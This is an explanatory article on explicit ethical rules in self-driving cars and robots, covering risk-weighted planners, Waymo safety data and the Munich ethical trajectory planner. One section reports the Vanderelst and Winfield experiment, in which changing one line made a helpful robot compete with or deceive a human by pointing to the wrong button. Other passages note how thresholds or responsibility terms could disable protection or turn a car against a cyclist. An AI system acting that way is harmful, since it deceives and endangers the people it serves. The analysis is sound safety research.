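# Ethical decision-making in self-driving cars: explicit rules, manipulation and security

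## Explicit ethical agents and how a self-driving car decides

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. In traffic, each choice of speed and position makes a collision more likely for some people nearby and less likely for others. For more than a decade, engineers and philosophers have debated whether the software should make these choices by explicit ethical rules, meaning rules about harm and fairness that the car computes with and that people can read and change. The alternative is to design the car to drive safely and leave ethics out of its code.

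### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The terms used in this debate come from the philosopher James Moor, who described four kinds of ethical machine in 2006 and explained them to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). One kind, the ethical-impact agent, is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A navigation app that sends commuters down a street with a school on it is also an ethical-impact agent.

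An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Moor's example is the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they fly too near the ground. Automatic emergency braking in a car is similar. It stops for a pedestrian, though nothing in its code represents a duty to pedestrians. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles, applies them to each situation and resolves conflicts between them. Such a car might store the principle that nobody outside the vehicle should face more risk than its occupants, and check each possible path against it. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and human drivers are the only such agents on the road.

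Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones would be too modest a goal. A sophisticated explicit agent still seemed futuristic to Moor in 2009, but roboticists have since built simple ones in laboratories. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the results of each possible action. In a later laboratory experiment, researchers made such a robot harm instead of help by changing one line of code.

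In a car, the line between implicit and explicit is less sharp than in Moor's examples. If engineers program a car to leave every cyclist a safety margin of 1.5 metres, the car is an implicit ethical agent, even if they chose that number after a long moral argument. If the software instead stores how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's and uses this to calculate the gap on each road, the car is an explicit ethical agent. The two cars might leave the same gap on most days, but somebody can find and change the moral judgement only in the explicit agent's code.

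### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car on a two-lane road might have a cyclist ahead of it near the kerb and a truck approaching in the opposite lane. Researchers call the car whose decisions they are studying the ego vehicle, and they call the cyclist, who has no bodywork for protection, a vulnerable road user. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2018) describes the car's work as a continuous loop of sensing, thinking and acting.

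A self-driving car first has to sense its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the main American operator of driverless taxis, explains that cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. The software combines these readings into one picture of the scene, which might include a cyclist 30 metres ahead and a truck 150 metres away. If the camera detects an obstacle and the radar doesn't, the software weights the two readings in the way its engineers chose beforehand.

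Next the software predicts what everyone will do. The truck will almost certainly keep to its lane. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but may swerve around a drain or fall. Planning software, called the planner, then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It generates candidate trajectories, each a path with speeds along it, compares them and selects one. Control software turns the selected trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The loop then runs again with the cyclist in a new position.

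Engineers could build an ethical rule into a self-driving car at several points. In sensing, they decide which facts about people the car registers. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists. If the car simply maximised overall safety, it would always hit the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, and software that never registers helmets cannot choose on that basis. In prediction, engineers decide how unlikely a swerve must be before the car ignores it. The planner is the most natural place for an explicit rule because it already compares options, and a principle about harm can be added to the comparison. Designers can also put the rule in a separate ethical layer, which predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it against ethical rules and can override the main controller.

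### Risk, weights and constraints on one stretch of road

In the technical sense, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm to a person. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) proposed that a car multiply the severity of each possible outcome of a trajectory by its probability, then add up the results. Goodall observed that estimating the probabilities is the hardest technical problem in this method, while assigning the severities is the hardest moral one.

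The table below applies this to the cyclist and the truck, using invented risks measured in billionths of a death. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is four in a billion and the expected harm is half as bad as death, the cyclist's risk is 2. Delay needs a value too, or the car would never overtake anyone. Goodall quotes the US Department of Transportation's recommended planning values of $9.4 million for a death prevented and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, ten seconds of one passenger's time equals about 4 billionths of a death.

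| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Cost of delay | Total, equal weights | Total, cyclist's risk counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds behind the cyclist | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Pass with a narrow gap | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Pass with a wide gap, nearer the truck | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

A weight is a number that sets how much one principle or one person's risk counts in the planner's total cost. With equal weights, the narrow pass has the lowest total, so the car chooses it. If an engineer doubles the weight on the cyclist's risk, the wide pass has the lowest total and the passenger bears most of the risk, even though the situation on the road is the same.

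A hard constraint is a rule that the planner may not trade against other goals. Suppose no manoeuvre may expose any one person to a risk above 1. The narrow pass breaks that limit for the cyclist and the wide pass breaks it for the passenger, so the car waits, regardless of the delay. Constraints protect individuals from being exposed to too much risk for other people's convenience, but they can leave a car with no permitted option. Goodall warns that such a car might stop dead on a fast road, or accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a crash when braking would have made the crash mild. A planner that only adds up weighted risks can always choose a manoeuvre, though sometimes it chooses a bad one.

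Goodall reproduces a table of such numbers from a 2015 Google patent. It covers a car that is stuck behind a truck at a junction and could change lanes to see the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. The magnitudes are examples, and a working car may use quite different ones.

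### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

Public discussion of these choices started with the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram heading for five people, who can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch. Writers on self-driving cars replaced the tram with a car. In their version, a child runs out in front of a tunnel, and the software must choose between hitting the child and hitting the tunnel wall, which would kill the occupant. The largest study of this kind was the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices between pairs of imagined crashes. On the whole they preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over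 the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

Goodall grants that such cases expose people's intuitions and test a proposed rule at its extremes, but they are misleading as a picture of driving. A real car usually has more than two options, and in the tunnel it could swerve part of the way in case the child moves. The outcomes are also uncertain. The car may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she steps out, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Goodall also worried that, because hardly any driver ever faces a fatal dilemma, critics who find the trolley problem absurd would dismiss the whole subject. Goodall proposed studying how cars manage ordinary risk, and much research has since done so. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for instance, presents an algorithm meant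 to distribute risk fairly among road users.

Many engineers think a well-designed car should never reach such a dilemma. Holstein and colleagues call the trolley framing "grossly misleading", because a dilemma is constructed to have no good solution, whereas people can always tell better solutions to an engineering problem from worse ones. They see the ethical questions in design decisions, such as whether a manufacturer fits a cheap sensor that makes errors more likely. Their argument has merit, because a car that slows down before a blind bend probably saves more lives than one with a carefully argued rule about whom to hit.

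Goodall pointed out, however, that even a perfect car will sometimes crash. For example, a car boxed in at a red light cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind. Ethical rules also matter in ordinary driving, because a car's position on the road affects who bears the risk. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total harm, it moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, without anyone having consulted either group. Similarly, any gap a car leaves beside a cyclist divides the danger between the people inside the car and those outside it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that manufacturers have an incentive to favour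 their own passengers in this division.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in some cities. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) counted 8,000 of them in about 20 cities in 2025, most of them in the United States and China. By November 2026 Waymo alone served 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The largest service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go. It also carries passengers in Dubai without a driver, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026).

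These taxis are Level 4 vehicles on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and speeds the system is designed for. For a robotaxi, the domain is typically a mapped part of one city. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo's riders can now go to Torrance but cannot yet call a car to the airport.

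The best outside evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind those figures, that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

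Waymo has since reported that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Nothing in these figures suggests that the cars protect their passengers by endangering people outside. But the figures cannot show how a car divides the remaining risk, because a planner could favour its passengers in every close pass and still hit far fewer cyclists than human drivers do.

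### Ethical rules in commercial planners

To find out how a commercial car divides risk, outsiders would need to see its weights and constraints, and Waymo discloses very little about these. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software from sensor fusion through prediction to trajectory generation, and says that engineers train the driving model to be safe, comfortable and compliant. Waymo's 2026 account adds that a separate onboard system checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Neither account mentions an ethical rule or gives a weight for a cyclist's risk against a passenger's.

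The trajectory check is positioned like an ethical layer and can veto trajectories as one would, but its rules come from physics and traffic law. Based on public evidence, Waymo's car is therefore an implicit ethical agent. Its engineers may have built decisions about fairness into the system, but people outside the company cannot tell.

Tesla instead uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a network learns its passing distances from the drivers in the videos, along with their other habits around cyclists. Nobody has to specify a number for the cyclist's risk, so there may be none for an inspector to read or an engineer to correct.

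## The ethical layer and the one-line change that reverses it

Outsiders cannot find the line of code, if there is one, that weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's in a commercial robotaxi, but a comparable line can be easy to find in a laboratory robot. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a small humanoid robot that helps a person win a game. When the two roboticists changed one line of code in the robot's ethical layer, it beat the person to the prize instead. A third version of the line caused the robot to make the person lose.

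### A fourth level of control

Vanderelst and Winfield had described the layer's design a year earlier, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). The design builds on the three levels of software that control most robots. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level divides the goal into tasks, such as following a corridor and opening a door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements of the motors. The ethical layer is a fourth level, which checks proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out. Because the ethical reasoning is in a separate layer rather than spread through the other levels, it works as a fail-safe, and engineers can inspect and test it without examining the rest of the controller.

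The ethical layer uses simple models of the robot, the people nearby and their surroundings to simulate what would happen if the robot took each action open to it. Most earlier designs for ethical robots instead used formal logic to check whether an action would break a rule. The layer then reduces each predicted result to one number, the action's desirability. This approach is consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their results, and the formula for desirability determines which ethical rules the robot follows.

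Vanderelst and Winfield first tried the layer with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These require a robot to keep people from harm, obey orders unless that would harm someone, and protect itself when the first two duties allow it. One NAO robot, a humanoid about 60 centimetres tall, ran the layer, and a second NAO stood in for a human. Each robot's safety score rose with its distance from a spot the experimenters declared dangerous. If the human's predicted score was 0.75 or lower, the layer used only that score. Above 0.75, it counted the robot's own safety and any order from the human. The robot avoided the dangerous spot when it had no orders, and walked there when the human told it to. When the human headed for the danger, the robot stepped into the human's path, even if it had orders to go elsewhere.

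### The shell game

In 2014 a BBC radio presenter asked Winfield whether anyone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield recalls in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the answer was obviously yes, but that it was not yet clear how easy it would be to make an ethical robot unethical.

Vanderelst designed an experiment around the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and takes bets on where it is. An honest assistant with X-ray vision would point out the correct cup. In the laboratory, two marked positions on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena replaced the cups and served as buttons. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. The correct button counted as a reward and the wrong one as a penalty.

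A red NAO again played the human. At the start of each trial, the experimenters gave it one of the buttons as its destination, but it had no information about which button was correct. A blue NAO with the ethical layer acted as the assistant, and the experimenters gave it the correct answer. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, so the assistant did not have to work out either robot's position.

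The layer ran through three modules about once a second. The generation module listed five actions for the assistant: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button or point to the right button.

The prediction module then estimated the final positions of the human and the assistant for each action. It compared the human's direction of travel with the direction to each button, and took the button with the smaller angle as the human's goal. It then extended both robots' paths at their current speeds. If the paths came within half a metre, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both ran software for avoiding obstacles. If the assistant pointed to a button, the module predicted that the human would drop any other plan and go to that button.

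The evaluation module converted those positions into a score for each action. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, the layer overrode the controller and enforced the best action. Otherwise, the robot continued its current action.

### One formula, three robots

The score is an S-shaped function of distance:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. A human who ends up at the wrong button has d = 0 and scores 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. The score rises to 0.5 at 25 centimetres, 0.92 at half a metre and 0.999 at one metre. The 0.25 sets the midpoint of the curve and the 10 sets its steepness. Vanderelst and Winfield had used the same two values in 2017, explaining that they chose them arbitrarily and that other values gave similar behaviour.

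The layer calculates q once for the human and once for the assistant. A single line of code then uses these values to set the total that decides the assistant's action. The total is the human's q in the ethical robot, the assistant's own q in the competitive robot, and the negative of the human's q in the aggressive robot.

The table below uses invented distances to work through a case in which the human is walking towards the wrong button. The buttons are two metres apart, and the assistant stands a metre from each and can reach the wrong button before the human does.

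| Assistant's action | Human's final distance from wrong button | Assistant's final distance from wrong button | Ethical total | Competitive total | Aggressive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 m | 1 m | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 1.000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | 2 m | 1 m | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
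| Point to the wrong button | 0 m | 1 m | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot gets its highest total by pointing to the correct button. In the experiment it did so, and the human changed course and won. The competitive robot does best by walking to the correct button itself, though only by a thousandth of a point. The formula doesn't reward winning, and this action scores highest only because the correct button is the farthest place from the wrong one. For the aggressive robot, three actions tie at −0.08, and all of them leave the human at the wrong button. In the experiment it stood still and let the human lose.

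The effect of the 0.2 rule depends on which actions the layer compares. In the 2017 robot, the layer compared the best action with the second best, so that measurement noise would not make the robot switch back and forth between similar options. With the distances in the table, that comparison would have kept both the ethical and the competitive robot from acting. The ethical robot's second-best option, blocking the human's way, scores only 0.08 less than pointing. In the shell game, the layer compared the best action with the worst, and that gap is about 0.92 for all three robots.

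When the human started towards the correct button, the ethical robot did not interfere. The competitive robot walked to the same button and blocked the human's path. For the aggressive robot, pointing to the wrong button scored −0.08 and every other action scored about −1, so it pointed to the wrong button, and the human turned round and lost. Vanderelst and Winfield published traces of 18 runs, three for each robot in each of the two situations. These are enough to demonstrate the behaviour but not to estimate how often it would fail.

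### How much one line can do

The experiment showed that the same prediction method can serve opposite purposes. All three robots generated the same five actions and predicted the outcomes in the same way. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs to know where people are going and how they will react to help them, and it can use the same knowledge to cheat them. Prediction is also useful to a robot with no ethical rule. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a robot that used a similar internal simulation to get down a corridor among five others that moved at random. It travelled slightly farther than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but none of the others came within its safety radius.

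A single line was enough partly because this robot's whole moral judgement was one number, so a minus sign could turn its best action into its worst. The list of actions also mattered, because the generation module always included pointing to the wrong button, which an ethical assistant never has a reason to do. If the programmers had left that action out, the aggressive robot's four remaining actions would all score about −1 when the human headed for the correct button. Because the best and worst would differ by less than 0.2, the layer would not intervene and the human would win. The robot could still stand by while the human made a mistake, but making it sabotage a correct choice would require adding the missing action as well as the minus sign. The competitive robot would be unaffected, since it only needs to walk.

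The aggressive robot's deception was also guaranteed to work, because the experimenters had programmed the red robot to follow any pointing gesture and the prediction module assumed that it would. A real person who lost twice on the assistant's advice would probably stop taking it. The trials therefore measured how the assistant behaved, but not whether it could deceive a person.

The assistant also had certain information about which button was correct. A car doesn't, and its situation is closer to Goodall's example of a pedestrian with a 70% chance of stepping out. The shell-game layer predicted one outcome for each action, without a probability, so it did not calculate risk as a car's planner must. It also considered one human at a time, so it never had to divide danger between a passenger and a cyclist.

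Nobody tested the ethical layer in a car, which would travel much farther between updates. In the 2017 experiments, the faster NAO robot walked at about 8 centimetres a second, so a layer that ran once a second could update the robot's action about every 8 centimetres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 14 metres in one second.

More frequent checks would not have solved every problem. Winfield reports trials in which two stand-in humans headed for danger at the same time and the robot had no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials, it set off towards one, then switched to the other. Winfield attributes this partly to the constant re-evaluation, which made the robot "pathologically indecisive".

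The robots' models of people were also crude, treating a human as an object that keeps moving in a straight line unless something blocks it. In some trials Winfield's team refined this slightly by having the robot call out "danger!" If the human replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the human as responsible and did not step in, but a cyclist cannot give a car that kind of answer.

Vanderelst and Winfield changed their conclusion between the preprint and the published paper, although the experiment stayed the same. In the preprint (2016), they advocated building ethical robots. By 2018, they doubted that giving driverless cars explicit ethics was wise because of dishonest manufacturers, adjustable settings and hackers, risks they had not tested in the robot experiment.

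### Readable rules in place of a single score

Winfield and other colleagues later rebuilt the layer without the single score. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues explain in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a single score is quick to compute and easy to tune, but people have trouble understanding decisions based on it. The score also makes formal verification difficult, because software that tries to check every possible case must handle an enormous range of values.

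In the new version, tested with NAO robots in a similar arena, the layer keeps several measurements separate and compares them in order. It first compares how close each action leaves the human to danger. If two actions are equally acceptable, it compares how well each carries out the robot's task or orders, then the danger to the robot itself. The layer records every comparison and the rule it applied in a log that investigators can read afterwards.

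Bremner and colleagues also proved that the decision module's choices always follow Asimov's laws, given the information it receives. They used a model checker, a program that explores every combination of information the module could receive. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will act ethically if a sensor or a prediction is wrong.

This design still has adjustable numbers. The layer treats two actions as equally safe for the human if both keep the human beyond a threshold distance from danger, 1.5 metres in the experiments. A similar threshold applies to the robot, and raising it makes the robot more likely to protect itself. Someone could corrupt the robot by changing a threshold or reordering the comparisons, but the change would be visible, and rerunning the model checker could expose a reordering that broke the laws.

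Some newer designs instead learn the ethical judgement from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and used it to screen written tasks for a simulated robot arm. The system combines the model's estimate that a task is unsafe with two measures of how confident that estimate is. If the total reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The model classified about 73% of test descriptions correctly, but it classified 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, as acceptable. The system has no line stating a moral rule that somebody could reverse, but it does have one that compares the total with the threshold, and setting that threshold high enough would switch the protection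 off.

Written rules have also become fast enough to check while a robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a care robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. One rule tells the robot to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient how to proceed. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones. Adding a minus sign would not reverse a rule like this, but someone could delete the clause about alerting the nurse.

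The system selected the action that its rules required in all 750 randomly generated test situations. This shows that the software applies its rules faithfully, which it would also do if the rules were bad. The checks added 76 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about a metre. In a separate demonstration, an ARI humanoid robot followed the exercise rule.

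The rules sit outside the robot's core software, so staff can add, remove or rewrite them without changing that software. De Sanctis and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a care home could adapt a robot's ethics to each patient's values and preferences.

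## Planners that weigh the risk to each road user

The ethical layers in laboratory robots mostly protected one person at a time, but a car has to distribute risk among everyone near it. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed a planner that uses explicit ethical rules to do this. Their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in Nature Machine Intelligence in February 2023. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the planner at greater length and tests it further.

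All of these tests took place in simulation. The university's press office announced that the software would go on to road tests in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023), but the dissertation still lists road tests as future work.

### From many candidates to one trajectory

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories, sorts them into levels of validity, calculates a cost for each one in the best level, and selects the one with the lowest cost. The candidates all follow the same route but end at different distances from the centre of the lane and at different speeds. Each covers the next two seconds. Longer trajectories took more computing time and brought no significant improvement.

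For every candidate, the planner calculates a separate risk for each road user. A neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of past movement to predict where a cyclist, for example, will most likely be at each tenth of a second, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around that point. The probability of a collision at any moment is the share of this spread that overlaps the car's outline. The planner keeps only the highest risk over the next two seconds, because hitting the cyclist after 1.0 seconds and after 1.1 seconds would be the same crash.

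The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. The lowest level holds trajectories that the car could not physically drive, the second holds those that lead to a predicted collision, and the third holds those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, a limit that people set in advance. All other trajectories are valid and form the top level. The planner compares only the trajectories in the highest level that contains any. If any are valid, it weighs risk against comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise, it minimises risk alone.

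This arrangement addresses Goodall's warning that hard constraints can leave a car with no permitted option. The risk limit is a hard constraint as long as at least one candidate meets it, but the planner can still choose when none does.

Geisslinger shows the effect of the limit with the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with a line of trucks oncoming. Without a limit, the car overtook, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the danger. With a limit of one in ten million, the same software stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances. The planner has to look far enough ahead for this method to work. With a horizon of one second, it could not properly assess the danger of pulling out.

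### Estimating harm from speed and mass

The harm to a road user A in a collision with B depends first on how abruptly A's speed changes:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction is larger for the lighter party, so that party's speed changes more. Suppose a 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 18, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by about 17 kilometres an hour and the car's by less than one.

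A second formula converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger took the coefficients from American crash records, using one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability that the person suffers an injury of grade three (serious) or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, so a risk of 0.01 means a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an injury.

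On this scale a death counts no more than a badly broken leg. The Munich researchers accepted this because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out age and gender, in line with ethics guidelines and laws against weighing people by personal traits.

The crash data nearly introduced an unintended bias. In the American records, a crash into the driver's side looked more harmful than the same crash into the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner that used those figures would have tended to direct unavoidable impacts towards front-seat passengers. Geisslinger corrected this by treating both sides of the vehicle alike.

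### Four principles in one sum

Once every road user has a risk R, the planner uses four cost terms to compare candidate trajectories that endanger different people. Three of the terms represent familiar ideas about fair distribution. Geisslinger argues that none of these three is acceptable on its own, and illustrates this for each with a hypothetical choice between two options.

| Principle | What the planner minimises | A bad choice it would make alone |
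|---|---|---|
| Total risk (the "Bayes principle") | The average risk across all road users | A 50% chance of the worst harm for one person, over a 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each of two people |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Certain and maximal harm to two people, over a 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one of them |
| Worst-off (the "maximin principle") | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | Certain harm of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people, over a 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each |

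The fourth principle, responsibility, gives each road user i a factor rᵢ, from zero to just under one, that lowers how much that person's risk counts. The software sets this factor by working out the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision with a cyclist would happen outside the cyclist's area, for instance because the cyclist had run a red light, the software treats the cyclist as responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small factor even when they obey every rule, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The researchers hoped the principle would discourage people from darting in front of cars on purpose. They did not settle how large the factor should be for each offence, though Geisslinger suggests that failing to signal should count for less than running a red light.

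With n road users, the complete risk cost in the dissertation is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) × (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ)

J_B, J_E and J_M are the costs for total risk, equality and the worst-off, and each w is the weight on the corresponding principle. A discount factor scales J_M down because J_M includes harm without multiplying it by its probability, which is usually tiny, and would otherwise be much larger than the other terms.

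The 2022 preprint left society to choose the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and acknowledged that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. Geisslinger later tested a way to find them through an online survey with nine choices between two options. Each option gave the probability and severity of injury for two people. The participants did not appear in the scenarios, an idea Geisslinger took from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own position.

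Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who clicked through too fast. Their average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. For 81% of participants, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. The principles therefore describe how these people chose, but most were young men and a large share were German. Geisslinger also points out that an average of differing opinions is a compromise, not a consensus.

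### When the cyclist is at fault

A simple case shows what the responsibility factor does. Trajectory A keeps the car close to a cyclist, and trajectory B moves it away from the cyclist and towards a wall. The risks in the table are invented and far higher than in normal traffic.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.02 |
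| Average risk, cyclist not responsible (r = 0) | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Adjusted average, r = 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Adjusted average, r = 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.020 |

If the cyclist has done nothing wrong, B has the lower average, so the planner selects it. The two trajectories tie when r is one third. When r is higher, the planner selects A, which exposes the cyclist to two and a half times as much risk as B does and the passenger to a third as much.

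With the other principles included, r must be higher before the planner switches to A. The equality term uses the full risks, with no reduction for responsibility, and these differ by 0.04 in A but only 0.01 in B. With the survey's weights, and assuming that the worst possible injury is the same on both trajectories, the planner would select A only if r exceeded about 0.79. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.04 for any one person would exclude A, however badly the cyclist had behaved.

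These results use the dissertation's formula, which divides the responsibility term by the number of road users. The preprint's formula averages the total risk but not the responsibility term. If the planner used only those two terms from the preprint's formula, its choice in the example would flip at a responsibility factor of one sixth instead of one third. Above one half, the cyclist's risk would count as a benefit, and the planner could lower the value of its cost function by passing closer. In a scene with ten road users, the risk to anyone with a factor above 0.1 would count as a benefit.

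According to the preprint, the planner never tries to endanger a responsible person without any benefit, but this is true only if the responsibility term is averaged too. Geisslinger warns in the dissertation that an unlimited responsibility term could make a car deliberately raise someone's risk, and introduces the division to prevent this. Without it, the car could act against a cyclist who had broken a traffic rule, much as a minus sign made the helpful robot in the shell game act against the person it was helping.

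Even with the right formula, a car often cannot determine who is to blame. Geisslinger describes a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle beyond the range of the self-driving car's sensors, so the driver appears responsible for the danger. The preprint includes a harder case from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in which one pedestrian runs into the road out of carelessness and another to escape an attacker. The software would give both pedestrians the same factor.

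### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Some reproduce recorded traffic in countries such as Germany, the United States and China, and others are handmade and deliberately dangerous. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. Avoiding a collision is therefore always up to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

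They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. The preprint gave the principles equal weights. The dissertation repeated the test with the survey's weights and also ran each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes in the dissertation's version. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, so each figure is roughly the expected number of serious injuries. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

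| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from calculating risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the standard one, and less harm to every group. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2%, but it reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and increased harm to the car's occupants by 6%.

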